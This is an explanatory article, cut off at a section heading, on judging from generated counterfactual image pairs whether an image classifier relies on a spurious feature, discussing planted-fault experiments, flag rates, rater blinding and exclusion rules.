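# Judging from generated image pairs whether a classifier relies on a feature

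## What a pair of images can show about a classifier

An image classifier is a computer program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as input and outputs a label such as "castle" or "palace". It computes a confidence score for each label on a fixed list and picks the label with the highest score. Accuracy on a set of test photographs measures how often that label is right, but does not show which properties of the picture produced it. If the test photographs show castles under grey skies and palaces under blue ones, a classifier can score well by relying on the weather instead of on walls and windows, but it will then mislabel new photographs of castles under blue skies.

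A tester can investigate whether a classifier relies on a feature by altering a picture until its label changes and then looking at what is different. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that does this with a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers and a requested label into a picture. For example, a tester might request a palace. The generator produces one under a clear sky, and the classifier labels it "palace". A search procedure then adjusts the generator's internal values in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's confidence in "castle" relative to every other label, and stops once "castle" leads by a set margin. The picture still shows a palace, but there are now clouds above it, although nothing in the search procedure refers to the sky. The original and altered pictures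 form a counterfactual pair.

The word "counterfactual" has its usual philosophical sense here. A counterfactual, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines it, describes how things would have turned out had one event gone differently and everything else stayed the same. With pictures, testers approximate "everything else stayed the same" by looking for a small change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem. For a two-class classifier whose score f is positive for the original label, it is to find the picture x̃ that

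minimises d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x is the original picture, d is a distance between pictures and M is the set of plausible pictures. The condition on M is there for a reason. Without it the search tends to end in an adversarial example, a faint, noise-like disturbance that flips the label and, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out, gives no information about the concepts the model uses. The generator keeps the search among pictures that look like something.

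### Reliance and where it comes from

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the classifier's output. Unwanted reliance usually arises when an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with the label in the training set.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all work well on the original arrangement, so no amount of testing on similar images can distinguish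 them. Similarly, most photographs of cows contain grass, and networks trained on them can fail to recognize a cow at the beach.

Larger and more accurate models still have the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that label pictures by matching them to text. Two of them scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. On a test that mixes city and country cars with city and country scenery, the same two models scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst combination.

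A classifier trained on a biased dataset is likely, but not certain, to rely on the biased feature. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tied image-compression settings to ImageNet classes with varying strictness, and found that the stricter the tie, the more those settings interfered with the trained network's labels. But the same bias can affect two networks differently, depending on their design and even their random starting values. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore measured reliance directly. It used drawings of two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in the position of their legs, made body colour and block shape correlate with the kind, trained a network, and then changed one attribute at a time. Moving the legs flipped the label in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1% and changing the block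 shape in 3.9%. Bending the body, which had no connection with the kind of animal, flipped it in 3.6%.

Changes to block shape and bending flip the label nearly equally often, but they differ in how consistently they move the network's score in one direction. A straight-line fit from the change in the attribute to the change in the score explained 75% of the variance for colour, 31% for shape and almost none for bending. Changing an irrelevant attribute occasionally flips the label, but the score can move either way, whereas an attribute the network has learned to use has a consistent effect. This is the best argument for checking which way a feature moved as well as whether it moved.

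### Why testers plant the fault themselves

Nobody has a list of the features an ordinary classifier relies on, so nobody can check a tester's conclusions against one. Testers get around this by injecting a fault. Dunn and colleagues collected several hundred pictures of castles and palaces, labelled each one "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, regardless of the building, and trained a classifier on them. A good inspection method should lead people to the sky, the injected feature. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, defend the same strategy by pointing out that "the ground truth is known". They planted twelve faults in one network, including a tendency to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada, and tested which tools helped people find them. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) continues the practice with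 a newer, pretrained generative model and a set of celebrity faces in which the experimenters had tied blond hair to gender.

Injecting a fault only helps if the classifier learns it. Dunn and colleagues checked each classifier on two small sets of held-back pictures, one biased like the training set, where it should do well, and one biased the opposite way, where it should do badly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stricter check. They added the planted signal to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the label changed to the class tied to that signal. They counted a model as faulty above 85% and as normal below 10%, and excluded models in between. Such a check also measures how strongly the classifier learned the fault, which varies a lot. In Casper and colleagues' experiment, pasted-in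 patches triggered the planted label more than 90% of the time, but naturally occurring objects such as the fork did so in only 31% to 43% of pictures. A tester who plants a weaker fault like this should not expect to see it in every pair.

### Why a person has to look

Subtracting one image in a pair from the other, pixel by pixel, is of little use. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) objects to pixel-by-pixel measures because they treat every pixel as independent of its neighbours, and *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) notes that a slight shift or crop can produce a large distance between pictures that look alike. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a dog that moves across a lawn, changing many pixels but not the meaning of the picture.

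Better distance measures exist, such as LPIPS, which the 2018 paper introduced. It compares the internal responses of a trained network to the two images and comes closer to human judgements of similarity. But it still yields one number for the whole picture, which measures how much the images differ, while the tester needs to know what differs. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) observes that this number does not account for whether colour, composition or content matters to the person comparing.

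If the injected feature is clouds, testers could instead train a detector to find clouds in the images. But someone would have to check the detector against human judgments, and it could find only clouds. Testers study injected faults so that they can later find faults nobody injected, and for those they won't know in advance which feature to look for.

A person, the rater, looks at the pair and flags it if they judge that the injected feature noticeably moved in the expected direction. This is the direction the feature should move if the classifier relies on it. In this example, the sky should get cloudier when the label goes from "palace" to "castle" and clearer when it goes from "castle" to "palace". If the sky clears when the label goes from "palace" to "castle", the rater does not flag the pair, however striking the change. Writing down the expected direction for each class helps, because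 it is easy to get backwards. Dunn and colleagues got it backwards in an illustrative sentence that pairs the wrong label "palace" with a cloudier sky, the reverse of the dataset they describe.

The flag rate is the number of flagged pairs divided by the number of pairs judged. If a rater judges 50 pairs and flags 30, the flag rate is 60%.

### From generator to classifier to rater

Before a planted fault can show up as a flag, the generator must be able to make the change, the classifier must respond to it, and the rater must see it and call it noticeable. Let g be the share of pairs in which the generator can produce the change, c the share of those in which the change actually helps to flip the label, and r the share of those in which the rater flags it. The share of pairs flagged by this route is

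g × c × r.

If the three factors were, for illustration, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be about 0.5. A tester who deliberately made a classifier use the sky would then see only about half of its pairs flagged, and could not tell from that rate alone which factor was responsible.

The generator can fail to make a change that its training photographs rarely show. One of the faults that Dunn and colleagues planted made a classifier expect leaves around oranges and none around lemons. The altered pictures often removed leaves from oranges but seldom added them to lemons, most likely because the generator hardly ever draws a lemon among leaves. A generator can also change more than it needs to. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) criticise techniques that alter the image directly for making spurious changes to the background.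 If such a change darkens the sky, a rater will flag the pair even though the classifier doesn't rely on the sky. A subtler version of this problem occurs when features are correlated in the generator's training photographs, for example when castles tend to stand under grey skies.

An image pair may fail to show a fault that a tester tried to train into a classifier because the classifier learned something else. A network meant to learn "cloudy" might have learned "pale in the upper half", and the search would then whiten the sky without adding clouds. A pair may also miss a fault because the classifier relies on several features and changing one of them is enough for the search. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a model that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. One altered picture removes the bow tie and the next removes the hat, so neither alone shows everything the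 model uses. Their method blocks changes it has already made so that the search has to find different ones.

False flags can arise here too, because the search may flip the label through some local quirk of the classifier. Bender and colleagues warn that such quirks occur even among plausible-looking pictures. When this happens, viewers see the clouds, but an imperceptible pattern flips the label. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that, without further testing, a generated feature that people can interpret may be acting through uninterpretable "hidden motifs".

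The results also depend on what the rater notices. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are largely invisible, so a classifier could depend on them heavily without raters flagging any pairs. Raters can see a slight thickening of cloud, but they differ in how much change they require before calling it noticeable. A rater who knows which feature the tester planted may also see it where little has changed. Dunn and colleagues judged their own pairs and admit to "some subjectivity". They suggest that a weak generator or a classifier that learned a different shortcut could explain their lower flag rates. They do not mention the rater, though missed changes would also lower the rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with language models. In *AuditBench*, they planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and found that investigators can fail to use relevant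 evidence that an auditing tool has uncovered.

### Three different claims

The same flagged pair can illustrate three different claims, which is partly why people move from one to another without noticing. The first, such as "the sky became cloudier in this pair," is about two pictures, and a careful look is enough to settle it. The second, such as "this classifier relies on the sky," is a causal claim about the classifier, and it extends to pictures nobody has generated. The third, such as "this method can detect faults of this kind," is about the testing procedure and involves other classifiers.

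Dunn and colleagues defend the use of unrealistic images by arguing that if a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace as a palace, and adding clouds changes its answer to "castle", then something is wrong with the classifier, however odd the palace. This is sound as long as only clouds were added, but often the image will have changed in other ways too. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people judged that around 80% of altered images still deserved their original label. In the remaining fifth, the building itself may have changed, and the classifier's new answer may even be correct. To establish that a classifier relies on a feature, it is safer to choose the feature in advance and change only that, as Sixt and colleagues did with their cartoon animals. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) attempts something similar with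 photographs, using an editing model to alter the visual details that a vision-language model cited as its evidence.

The claim about the method has to be tested with planted faults. The tester already knows that the classifier relies on the sky, so the raters' reports of how often the sky visibly changed show whether the procedure reveals such a fault. The flag rate does not have to be near 100% for this purpose. Dunn and colleagues found rates from 9% to 94% and argue only that these are well above zero, the rate they assign to existing methods. That seems a fair standard for showing that the method can work at all.

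With a classifier from the outside world, the tester has to infer from the flags whether it relies on a feature. Success on planted faults is not enough on its own to justify that inference, because it shows only how often flags appear when the fault is present. The tester also needs to know how often they appear when the fault is absent, which requires testing a comparable classifier without the planted fault as a control. Even a sky that changed at random would change in the expected direction in about half of the pairs in which it changed at all.

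Planted faults also differ from some other faults, because testers choose them to be visible and easy to name. Dunn and colleagues applied their method to EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, and produced at least 200 wrongly labelled images for every pair of classes they tried. The changes did not reduce to any single feature that a rater could have been told to look for.

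## One experiment in full: eight injected faults judged by eye

Dunn and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into each of eight classifiers, including the one that told castles from palaces by the sky. Each fault was meant to make the classifier ignore the objects in two ImageNet classes and tell the classes apart by an irrelevant feature, such as the snow or grass behind a wolf or husky, or the side a cup's handle is on. They limited each fault to two classes and one feature with an everyday name so that they could check by eye whether the method had found it.

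### Putting the faults in

They took a trained classifier and trained it further on several hundred hand-picked ImageNet photographs, some of them deliberately mislabelled. The wrong labels are important because they push the network to use the ground. If the training set held only correctly labelled wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the network could still tell the animals apart by their faces and get every picture right without using the ground. Once huskies on snow are labelled "wolf", the network can no longer predict the labels from faces, but it can still predict them from the ground.

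Dunn and colleagues then tested the networks on the two held-back sets of photographs, one biased like the training data and one biased the opposite way, to check whether each network had learned its bias. They say that the networks acquired their biases as intended, but they don't give the accuracies. Those would have shown whether some networks had learned their fault less thoroughly than others, which might explain why the eight flag rates differed so much.

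### Searching for a picture that changes the label

The pictures came from BigGAN, then one of the best image generators, trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network: it learned to make pictures by competing with a second network that was learning to tell them from real photographs. Given a class such as "castle", it turns each new list of random numbers into a different picture of a castle.

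BigGAN turns those numbers into a picture in 18 successive layers. To alter the picture, the experimenters kept the label and the random numbers as they were and added a correction to what a layer passes on:

aᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ

Here gᵢ is the computation that layer i performs, pᵢ is the correction, and aᵢ is the layer's output after the correction. When every pᵢ is zero, BigGAN produces the original picture.

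They corrected only the first six layers. In *Semantic Adversarial Perturbations using Learnt Representations*, Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2020) had tried corrections at each depth of the generator separately. Those near the start changed the shape, size, position and orientation of whole objects, those in the middle changed small details, and those near the end produced the faint pixel noise of an ordinary adversarial example. Corrections near the start are therefore better suited to producing differences that a person can see and name.

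The search looks for corrections p that make a chosen target label t win. It does so by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the picture x still is from that goal:

L(p) = max f_y(x) − f_t(x) + c, with the maximum taken over all labels y other than t.

f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that x belongs to class y. The first term is thus the confidence in the target's strongest rival, and c is a margin that the tester chooses. The loss drops below zero exactly when the target leads every rival by more than c. Say the target is "castle" and c is 0.2. If the classifier gives the original picture 0.90 for "palace" and 0.05 for "castle", the loss is 0.90 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 1.05. If some steps later the confidences are 0.35 and 0.60, the loss is −0.05 and the search stops. Without the margin, it would stop at pictures that the classifier only just calls castles.

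At each step, a computer calculates how a small change in each correction would affect the loss, then adjusts all the corrections slightly to lower it. This is possible because the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, whose outputs vary smoothly with their inputs.

The loss has no term for the size of the change. A counterfactual is usually defined as the nearest picture with a different label, but Dunn and colleagues found that they could leave distance out of the loss, because the corrections start at zero and grow slowly enough to be still small when the label flips. The altered picture stays close to the original only because the search stops early. If the search makes the lawn greener while making the sky cloudier, the loss doesn't penalize the change to the lawn. Larger steps save time but give cruder pictures. At the settings they used, a picture took 0.8 minutes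 on average, or about 21 hours of computing for the 1,600 pictures in the experiment.

### Does the altered palace still look like a palace?

The search could also succeed by turning the palace into a real castle, in which case the new label would be right. Dunn and colleagues rely on the 2020 work for assurance on this point. They cite a longer, retitled version of it that included a study with human judges.

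That study began with random combinations of a class, a list of random numbers and a target label. The experimenters generated a picture from each combination and dropped it if the classifier did not give it the intended label. Human judges then voted on whether the picture showed what it should. Those who accepted it went on to the altered version and chose one of four descriptions: an image of the named class, an image of something else, unclear, or not an image of anything meaningful. Judges who did not know what the class looked like could click a button to open a web image search. The majority vote decided the result, and according to the 2021 paper's summary, around 80% of the altered pictures kept their label.

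This figure covers only pictures whose originals the judges had accepted. Across the study's sixteen combinations of classifier and generator layers, they rejected an average of about 53 out of 192 unaltered pictures. In 2021 Dunn and colleagues cited the study as verifying that the generator can "consistently" make images that people would label as intended, which is a generous reading when more than a quarter failed. If the proportions carried over, both pictures would be acceptable in only about 58% of pairs (0.72 × 0.8). They may not carry over, since lemons and castles could well be easier for BigGAN to generate than the average ImageNet class.

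The targets also differed. The 2020 targets were random, so a judge might have to say whether a palace that the classifier now labelled a throne was still a palace. In 2021 the two classes were neighbours, such as "cup" and "coffee mug", which many people would struggle to tell apart. A small change is more likely to turn one such class into the other. The first version of the 2020 paper reports a similar effect with handwritten digits, which it calls "class smudging": even slight corrections early in the generator sometimes turned one digit into another. Requiring a specific wrong label also lowered the success rate. When the generator's input was altered, 84% of attempts fooled the classifier and kept the true digit if any wrong label was accepted, compared with 63% if it had to be a particular one.

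Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, independently compared five tools for generating test images, including this one, with the help of 220 people recruited online. Two automatic filters accepted 84% of the generated images as belonging to the classifier's domain, but the images did not always keep their original label. The filters matched human judgement 78% of the time and did worse on images as complex as ImageNet's. A tester therefore has to ask people whether the altered palace is still a palace.

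Uncertainty about a building's type matters less for the flag itself than for the further claim that the classifier's new label is a mistake. A rater can see clouds appear over a building without being sure what type of building it is.

### The scoring rule and the results

For each faulty network, Dunn and colleagues generated 200 pairs, 100 starting from each of the two classes. They compared the two pictures in each pair and recorded the proportion of pairs in which the injected feature had noticeably changed "in the direction that would indicate reliance on the fault". The percentages below are also counts, because there are 100 pairs for each starting class.

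| Injected rule | Expected change, first label to second | Flag rate | Expected change, second label to first | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | snow gives way to grass | 68% | grass gives way to snow | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | sky clouds over | 67% | sky clears | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | display goes dark | 48% | display lights up | 32% |
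| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | slope turns upward | 21% | slope turns downward | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | handle moves to the left | 15% | handle moves to the right | 16% |
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | colours fade | 94% | colours strengthen | 88% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | tongue appears | 25% | tongue disappears | 34% |
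| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | leaves disappear | 69% | leaves appear | 11% |

Altogether they flagged 706 of the 1,600 pairs, or 44%, but that average describes none of the faults well. The colour is obvious in the alps and volcanoes, whereas in the screwdrivers and pens a viewer would see the slope change as predicted in about one pair in seven.

The faults at the top and bottom of the range involve different kinds of change. Colour strength and cloudiness vary by degrees and cover a large part of the picture, so each small step of the search can remove a little colour from a mountain and slightly raise the classifier's confidence in "volcano". A mug's handle has to disappear from one side and appear on the other, and halfway through that change the image may be no closer to being classified as a "cup" than it was at the start. A search that moves only by small improvements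 will probably flip the label some other way. The rater's task differs too, since any visible fading counts as a change in colour, while a handle has to switch sides completely. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of the eight results, and Dunn and colleagues do not discuss it.

The colour result is a little odd given the choice of layers. Dunn and colleagues justify working on the first six by citing earlier research in which later layers dealt more with materials, edges and colours. Yet the fault that depends on colour has the highest flag rates. Presumably a change to an early layer can also alter colours through its effect on later layers.

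### Which way the sky should move

To illustrate the scoring rule, Dunn and colleagues suggest recording the proportion of images wrongly classified as palaces "for which the sky became noticeably cloudier". This contradicts their own table, in which the sky should clear when a castle turns into a "palace".

The mistake is almost certainly in the sentence, not the scoring. Later in the same paper they correctly describe clouds turning a palace into a castle, and rates of 67% and 73% would be hard to explain if they had marked pairs contrary to the rule they trained in. But a rater who followed the sentence as written would flag at most 27% of the pairs that began as castles, instead of 73%, because the sky became noticeably clearer in 73 of those 100 pairs and could have become cloudier in at most 27.

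Even the people who designed the experiment wrote the direction down backwards, so a rater on the hundredth pair can lose track of it too. Clouds and castles have some natural association, but nothing about the words "screen" and "monitor" suggests which of them should be switched on, and "ascending" and "descending" mean something for a pen only after everyone has agreed to read the picture from left to right. The remedy is to write one line for each direction before anyone sees a pair, such as "castle to palace: flag if the sky is clearer". Someone who settles the direction after seeing the pictures will tend to choose whichever change turned up more often.

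### Oranges, lemons and the low scores

The two directions differ most in the last row of the table. When the search turned an orange into a "lemon", leaves disappeared in 69 of 100 pairs. When it turned a lemon into an "orange", leaves appeared in 11 of 100. These rates average 40%, the same as for screens and monitors, where the rates were 48% and 32%. Reporting only the averages would make these two faults look equally easy to see.

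Dunn and colleagues suggest that rates could be low either because the network learned a different shortcut or because the generator is bad at producing the change. They favour the second explanation for the lemons. Generators of this type often leave out parts of their training data, which the paper lists among the threats to its validity.

The asymmetry between the two numbers supports them, because both came from the same classifier. If the classifier had learned some substitute for leaves, removing that substitute would have to remove leaves too, while adding it would rarely add them. A simpler explanation is that the generator can erase leaves more easily than it can add them.

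The choice of starting pictures may have widened the gap. The examples in the paper all begin with a picture that the faulty classifier labels correctly. A network that relies heavily on leaves would label a bare orange a lemon, so if every starting picture in the experiment was correctly labelled, most of the oranges had leaves that the generator could remove. The lemons would have started bare, and the generator would have had to add leaves. A simple way to test this would be to count how many of a few hundred unaltered BigGAN lemons have leaves, but Dunn and colleagues give no such count.

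It's much harder to choose between the explanations for pens and mugs, where the rates are low in both directions. If the generator cannot turn a pen round, the classifier has the fault and the procedure mostly missed it. If the classifier never learned to use the slope, the fault in the table isn't really there, and the low rate is closer to a correct answer. The held-back photographs cannot show which explanation is right, because a network that had learned a close substitute for the slope would also do well on one set and badly on the other. A tester could instead change only the slope and see whether the classifier's answer changes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) proposes a tool, Detect, that works this way, using a generator in which separate internal values control separate features.

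A better generator would also help. Dunn and colleagues expected generators to improve, and noted that their method would work with other kinds. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared three kinds on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations. On ImageNet, diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, produced more usable pictures that fooled the classifier than generative adversarial networks such as BigGAN did. For simple handwritten digits, an older, simpler kind of generator was good enough.

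### Who did the judging

Dunn and colleagues marked the pairs themselves. They say they took care to do so "without bias and according to a commonsense standard", but admit some subjectivity. They do not say how many of them took part or whether two people ever marked the same pair, and they give no figure for agreement. They had also planted the faults, so whoever looked at a mug knew to watch the handle.

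The 2020 study used a majority vote among its judges to decide whether a picture still showed a palace. That question was easier than the 2021 one, which leaves more room for opinion because "noticeably" has no fixed meaning. With 100 pairs in each direction, a rater who accepts ten doubtful pairs raises the rate by ten points. That hardly matters for the colour fault at 94%, but it would raise the rate for pens that became "screwdrivers" from 9% to 19%.

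The 2020 paper supplements its pictures with animations in which the change appears gradually, and notes that "comparing static images alone can be difficult to interpret". A slow change in a handle is easier to follow in an animation than across two stills, so people working from stills may miss some real changes.

They partly answer the worry about subjectivity by publishing the evidence. The supplement to the 2021 paper identifies the examples they took to show each flaw, so a sceptical reader can check the pairs and disagree. This is more useful than a general assurance of care, though someone else still has to provide the second opinion. *Software Artifact for Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) packages the software, and Dunn later developed the technique further in a doctoral thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*.

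### Better than zero

Dunn and colleagues also argue that the exact numbers do not matter much because, even if their judgements were biased, the method reveals the faults at least some of the time, whereas existing methods score zero.

Dunn and colleagues inferred that zero without having anyone rate pairs from the older methods. Most of those methods adjust individual pixels and keep the total change so small that a person can hardly see it, so they cannot produce a pair in which the sky, for example, visibly changes. To show how much their approach differs, Dunn and colleagues measured 1,000 of their own altered pictures. Every one differed from its original by much more than the usual pixel limits allow.

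They also tested whether the two approaches expose the same weaknesses, using classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand pixel changes. This training gave much less protection against changes made with the generator. Given pictures that had fooled EfficientNet-B4, the standard classifier without any planted fault, two of these classifiers correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel-adjusted ones, but only 27% and 24% of those made with the generator.

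The argument that older methods would detect none of the faults is weaker for a second group of these methods, which apply a fixed effect such as artificial fog. Dunn and colleagues hold that these could not detect such faults either. That is surely right for the faults involving tongues and handles, but a fog filter greys the whole image, including the sky, and might well make the classifier that relies on the sky call a palace a castle.

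This is a reasonable comparison between methods, since pixel methods could not have shown a change in the sky and the generator-based search did so in about 70% of pairs. But pixel methods would score zero on every classifier, including one that ignores the sky, so their score cannot be used to estimate how often the sky would happen to clear or cloud over when the generator-based search runs against an unbiased classifier. That rate is unlikely to be zero. If volcanoes in BigGAN's training photographs tend to be greyer than alps, for example, a push towards "volcano" may make a mountain greyer no matter which classifier does the labelling.

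Rates of 9%, 15% and 16% could therefore be signs of a fault or roughly what a sound classifier would give, and the experiment gives no way to tell which. Dunn and colleagues also ran the same search on the same eight pairs of classes against EfficientNet-B4. If they had marked those pictures by the same rule, counting the skies that cleared and the leaves that vanished, they would have had a rough control for every row of the table. They report no such count, and used the pictures to show that the method also finds errors in a leading classifier.

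## Selecting the pairs and instructing the raters

Dunn and colleagues planted the faults, generated the pairs and rated the pairs themselves. They mostly leave open whether to discard damaged pictures, what to show the raters and what to ask them, so anyone repeating their test has to decide. The most careful answers come from a study with no planted fault, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The study examined five classifiers that judge from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, or a harmless lookalike. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps, ModelDerm and DeepDerm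 come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition.

Each classifier had its own generators, trained to redraw a real photograph, the reference image, so that the classifier gives the redrawn version a chosen score. The generators redrew each reference image twice, once to make the classifier output "benign" and once to make it output "malignant". These two versions form an opposed pair. Two dermatologists compared the versions in each pair and recorded what differed.

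### Which pairs to leave out

Some generated pictures are not worth a rater's time, either because the classifier's answer did not change or because the picture is visibly damaged. DeGrave and colleagues used a computer to check that the two versions of each image fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists then separately inspected each remaining image for artefacts, such as blotches resembling water droplets, and either could reject it.

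They also kept a reference image only if its versions for all five classifiers had passed, so that they could compare the classifiers on the same photographs. This rule is strict because all ten images generated from a photograph have to pass. If each had an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten would pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). They kept 92 clinical photographs, taken with ordinary cameras, from a collection of 889, or about one in ten if they screened the whole collection. To roughly match that number, they took 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors make with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. With five classifiers, the 192 reference images gave 960 pairs.

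Every exclusion changes which pairs the flag rate describes. Suppose a tester generates 200 castle-and-palace pairs, discards 50 as damaged, and gets flags on 60 of the other 150. The flag rate is 40% for undamaged pairs only. Among all 200, the share with a visible change in the expected direction could be from 30% (60 of 200) to 55% (110 of 200), depending on how many of the discarded pairs would have shown that change.

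The discarded pairs may well differ from the rest. A generator that draws clouds badly will smear the skies it changes, and a strict screener will then discard much of the evidence that the classifier relies on the sky. A tester who discards pairs because "nothing much changed" makes the opposite error, since this removes unflagged pairs and can push the flag rate towards 100% for any classifier whose pairs sometimes show a change in the sky. Screeners should therefore reject a picture only for something they can see in that picture alone. If they see single images in random order, as DeGrave and colleagues' criterion allows, they cannot tell whether the sky changed. The tester should report the number of exclusions, and the reason for each, next to the flag rate.

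Dropping pairs because the label failed to change has a similar effect. The flag rate then covers only successful attempts, and attempts may fail more often on a classifier that ignores the sky than on one that depends on it. When a tester compares two classifiers, keeping only the starting pictures that worked for both prevents one classifier from being tested on an easier set. This loses fewer starting pictures than in the skin study, because with two classifiers and one altered picture each, only two images have to pass.

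Subject experts may not make the best screeners. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at four pictures of vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their colour. Three were real and one was AI-generated. Residents, who are doctors still in training, identified the generated picture more often than senior dermatologists did. One generated picture is weak evidence, but people can notice some flaws, such as a melted window in a picture of a building, without subject expertise.

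Screening also misses some images that are too damaged to assess. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study still came across such images while rating the pairs, and excluding every image that either of them had marked this way removed another 4%. Raters need a "cannot assess" option, or they will record "no change" for pictures they could not judge.

### What to put side by side

Dunn and colleagues compared an original with its altered version. This keeps the two directions of change separate, which revealed that the generator had trouble adding leaves to lemons. However, raters can mistake any side effect of the generator for a feature the classifier uses. If the original is a real photograph and the generator slightly softens whatever it redraws, every altered picture will be softer than its original, and a rater may report that the classifier uses softness.

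The generator redraws both pictures in an opposed pair, so any change it makes to every picture appears in both and doesn't show up as a difference between them. DeGrave and colleagues chose the format for this reason. It also makes the differences larger. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral dissertation with a later text of the same study, DeGrave (2024) explains that the generators aimed for scores of 0.05 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). In one example, Scanoma gave the reference image 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The reference image and the malignant version have the same label and scores only 0.12 apart, while the two generated versions are 0.86 apart. Dunn and colleagues' search stops once the new label leads by a set margin, so its changes tend to be smaller, and rates from the two kinds of pair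 shouldn't be compared with each other.

An opposed pair does not show which picture changed. If Dunn and colleagues had used opposed pairs for the fruit, they would have seen an orange with leaves next to a lemon without them, and could not have told whether the generator had added leaves to the orange or removed them from the lemon.

An opposed pair also doesn't cancel a generator's habit if that habit depends on the answer the tester requested. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on skin photographs without a red dot, then training a generator on photographs with a red dot in the corner of every melanoma. When they used the technique as originally published, the generator changed the dot according to the requested answer, although nothing in the classifier's training had taught it to use the dot. The cause was the discriminator, a second network that the generator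 competes with in training. Because the discriminator received the requested answer with each picture, it rewarded "malignant" pictures for resembling real melanomas in every respect, including the dot. When DeGrave and colleagues withheld the answer from the discriminator, the generator stopped changing the dot.

For the castle and palace fault, an original and its altered version are probably the better choice, provided that the same generator made both. The original then already shows most of the generator's tendencies, and the tester can count added and removed clouds separately.

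### Sides, order and what the rater knows

DeGrave and colleagues' software placed the benign version on the left or the right at random and shuffled the pairs from all the classifiers together. The dermatologists therefore did not know which classifier a pair came from or how it had classified each picture. For each difference, they chose one of "A only", "A > B", "A < B", "B only" and "different", and the software later converted A and B back to benign and malignant.

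With a planted fault, this arrangement also means the rater doesn't have to remember whether the sky should get cloudier or clearer. The rater says which picture is cloudier, and the tester looks up which one the classifier called "castle". If the tester gets the expected direction backwards, one correction to the lookup fixes the results for every pair, whereas nobody can correct the answers of a rater who gets confused halfway through.

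The pairs are shuffled because raters may become stricter or more lenient over a few hundred pairs. If all the pairs that started as palaces came first, such a change would look like a difference between palaces and castles. Pairs from the control classifier should be shuffled in with the rest for the same reason.

Blind rating takes little enough effort to use for small questions. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how an image generator turns a text prompt into a picture, suppressed the generator's internal representation of a cat early or late in the drawing process. Someone who did not know which pictures came from which condition then labelled them. The cat had disappeared from 72.2% of the pictures after early suppression and from none of the 36 after late suppression. The researchers had predicted this pattern, so a labeller who knew the conditions would have known what to expect in each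 picture.

Raters can sometimes guess the classifier's output even when the labels are hidden. Before listing differences, the dermatologists said which picture looked more like a melanoma, and for four of the five classifiers their answers generally matched the classifier's output. They could often have guessed which version was meant to be malignant, and a doctor who has just called a picture malignant may be more inclined to see it as darker. A rater looking at two buildings may likewise guess which one was classified as a castle. Asking about the building last at least avoids prompting that guess before the rater has answered the other questions.

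### How many raters, and which

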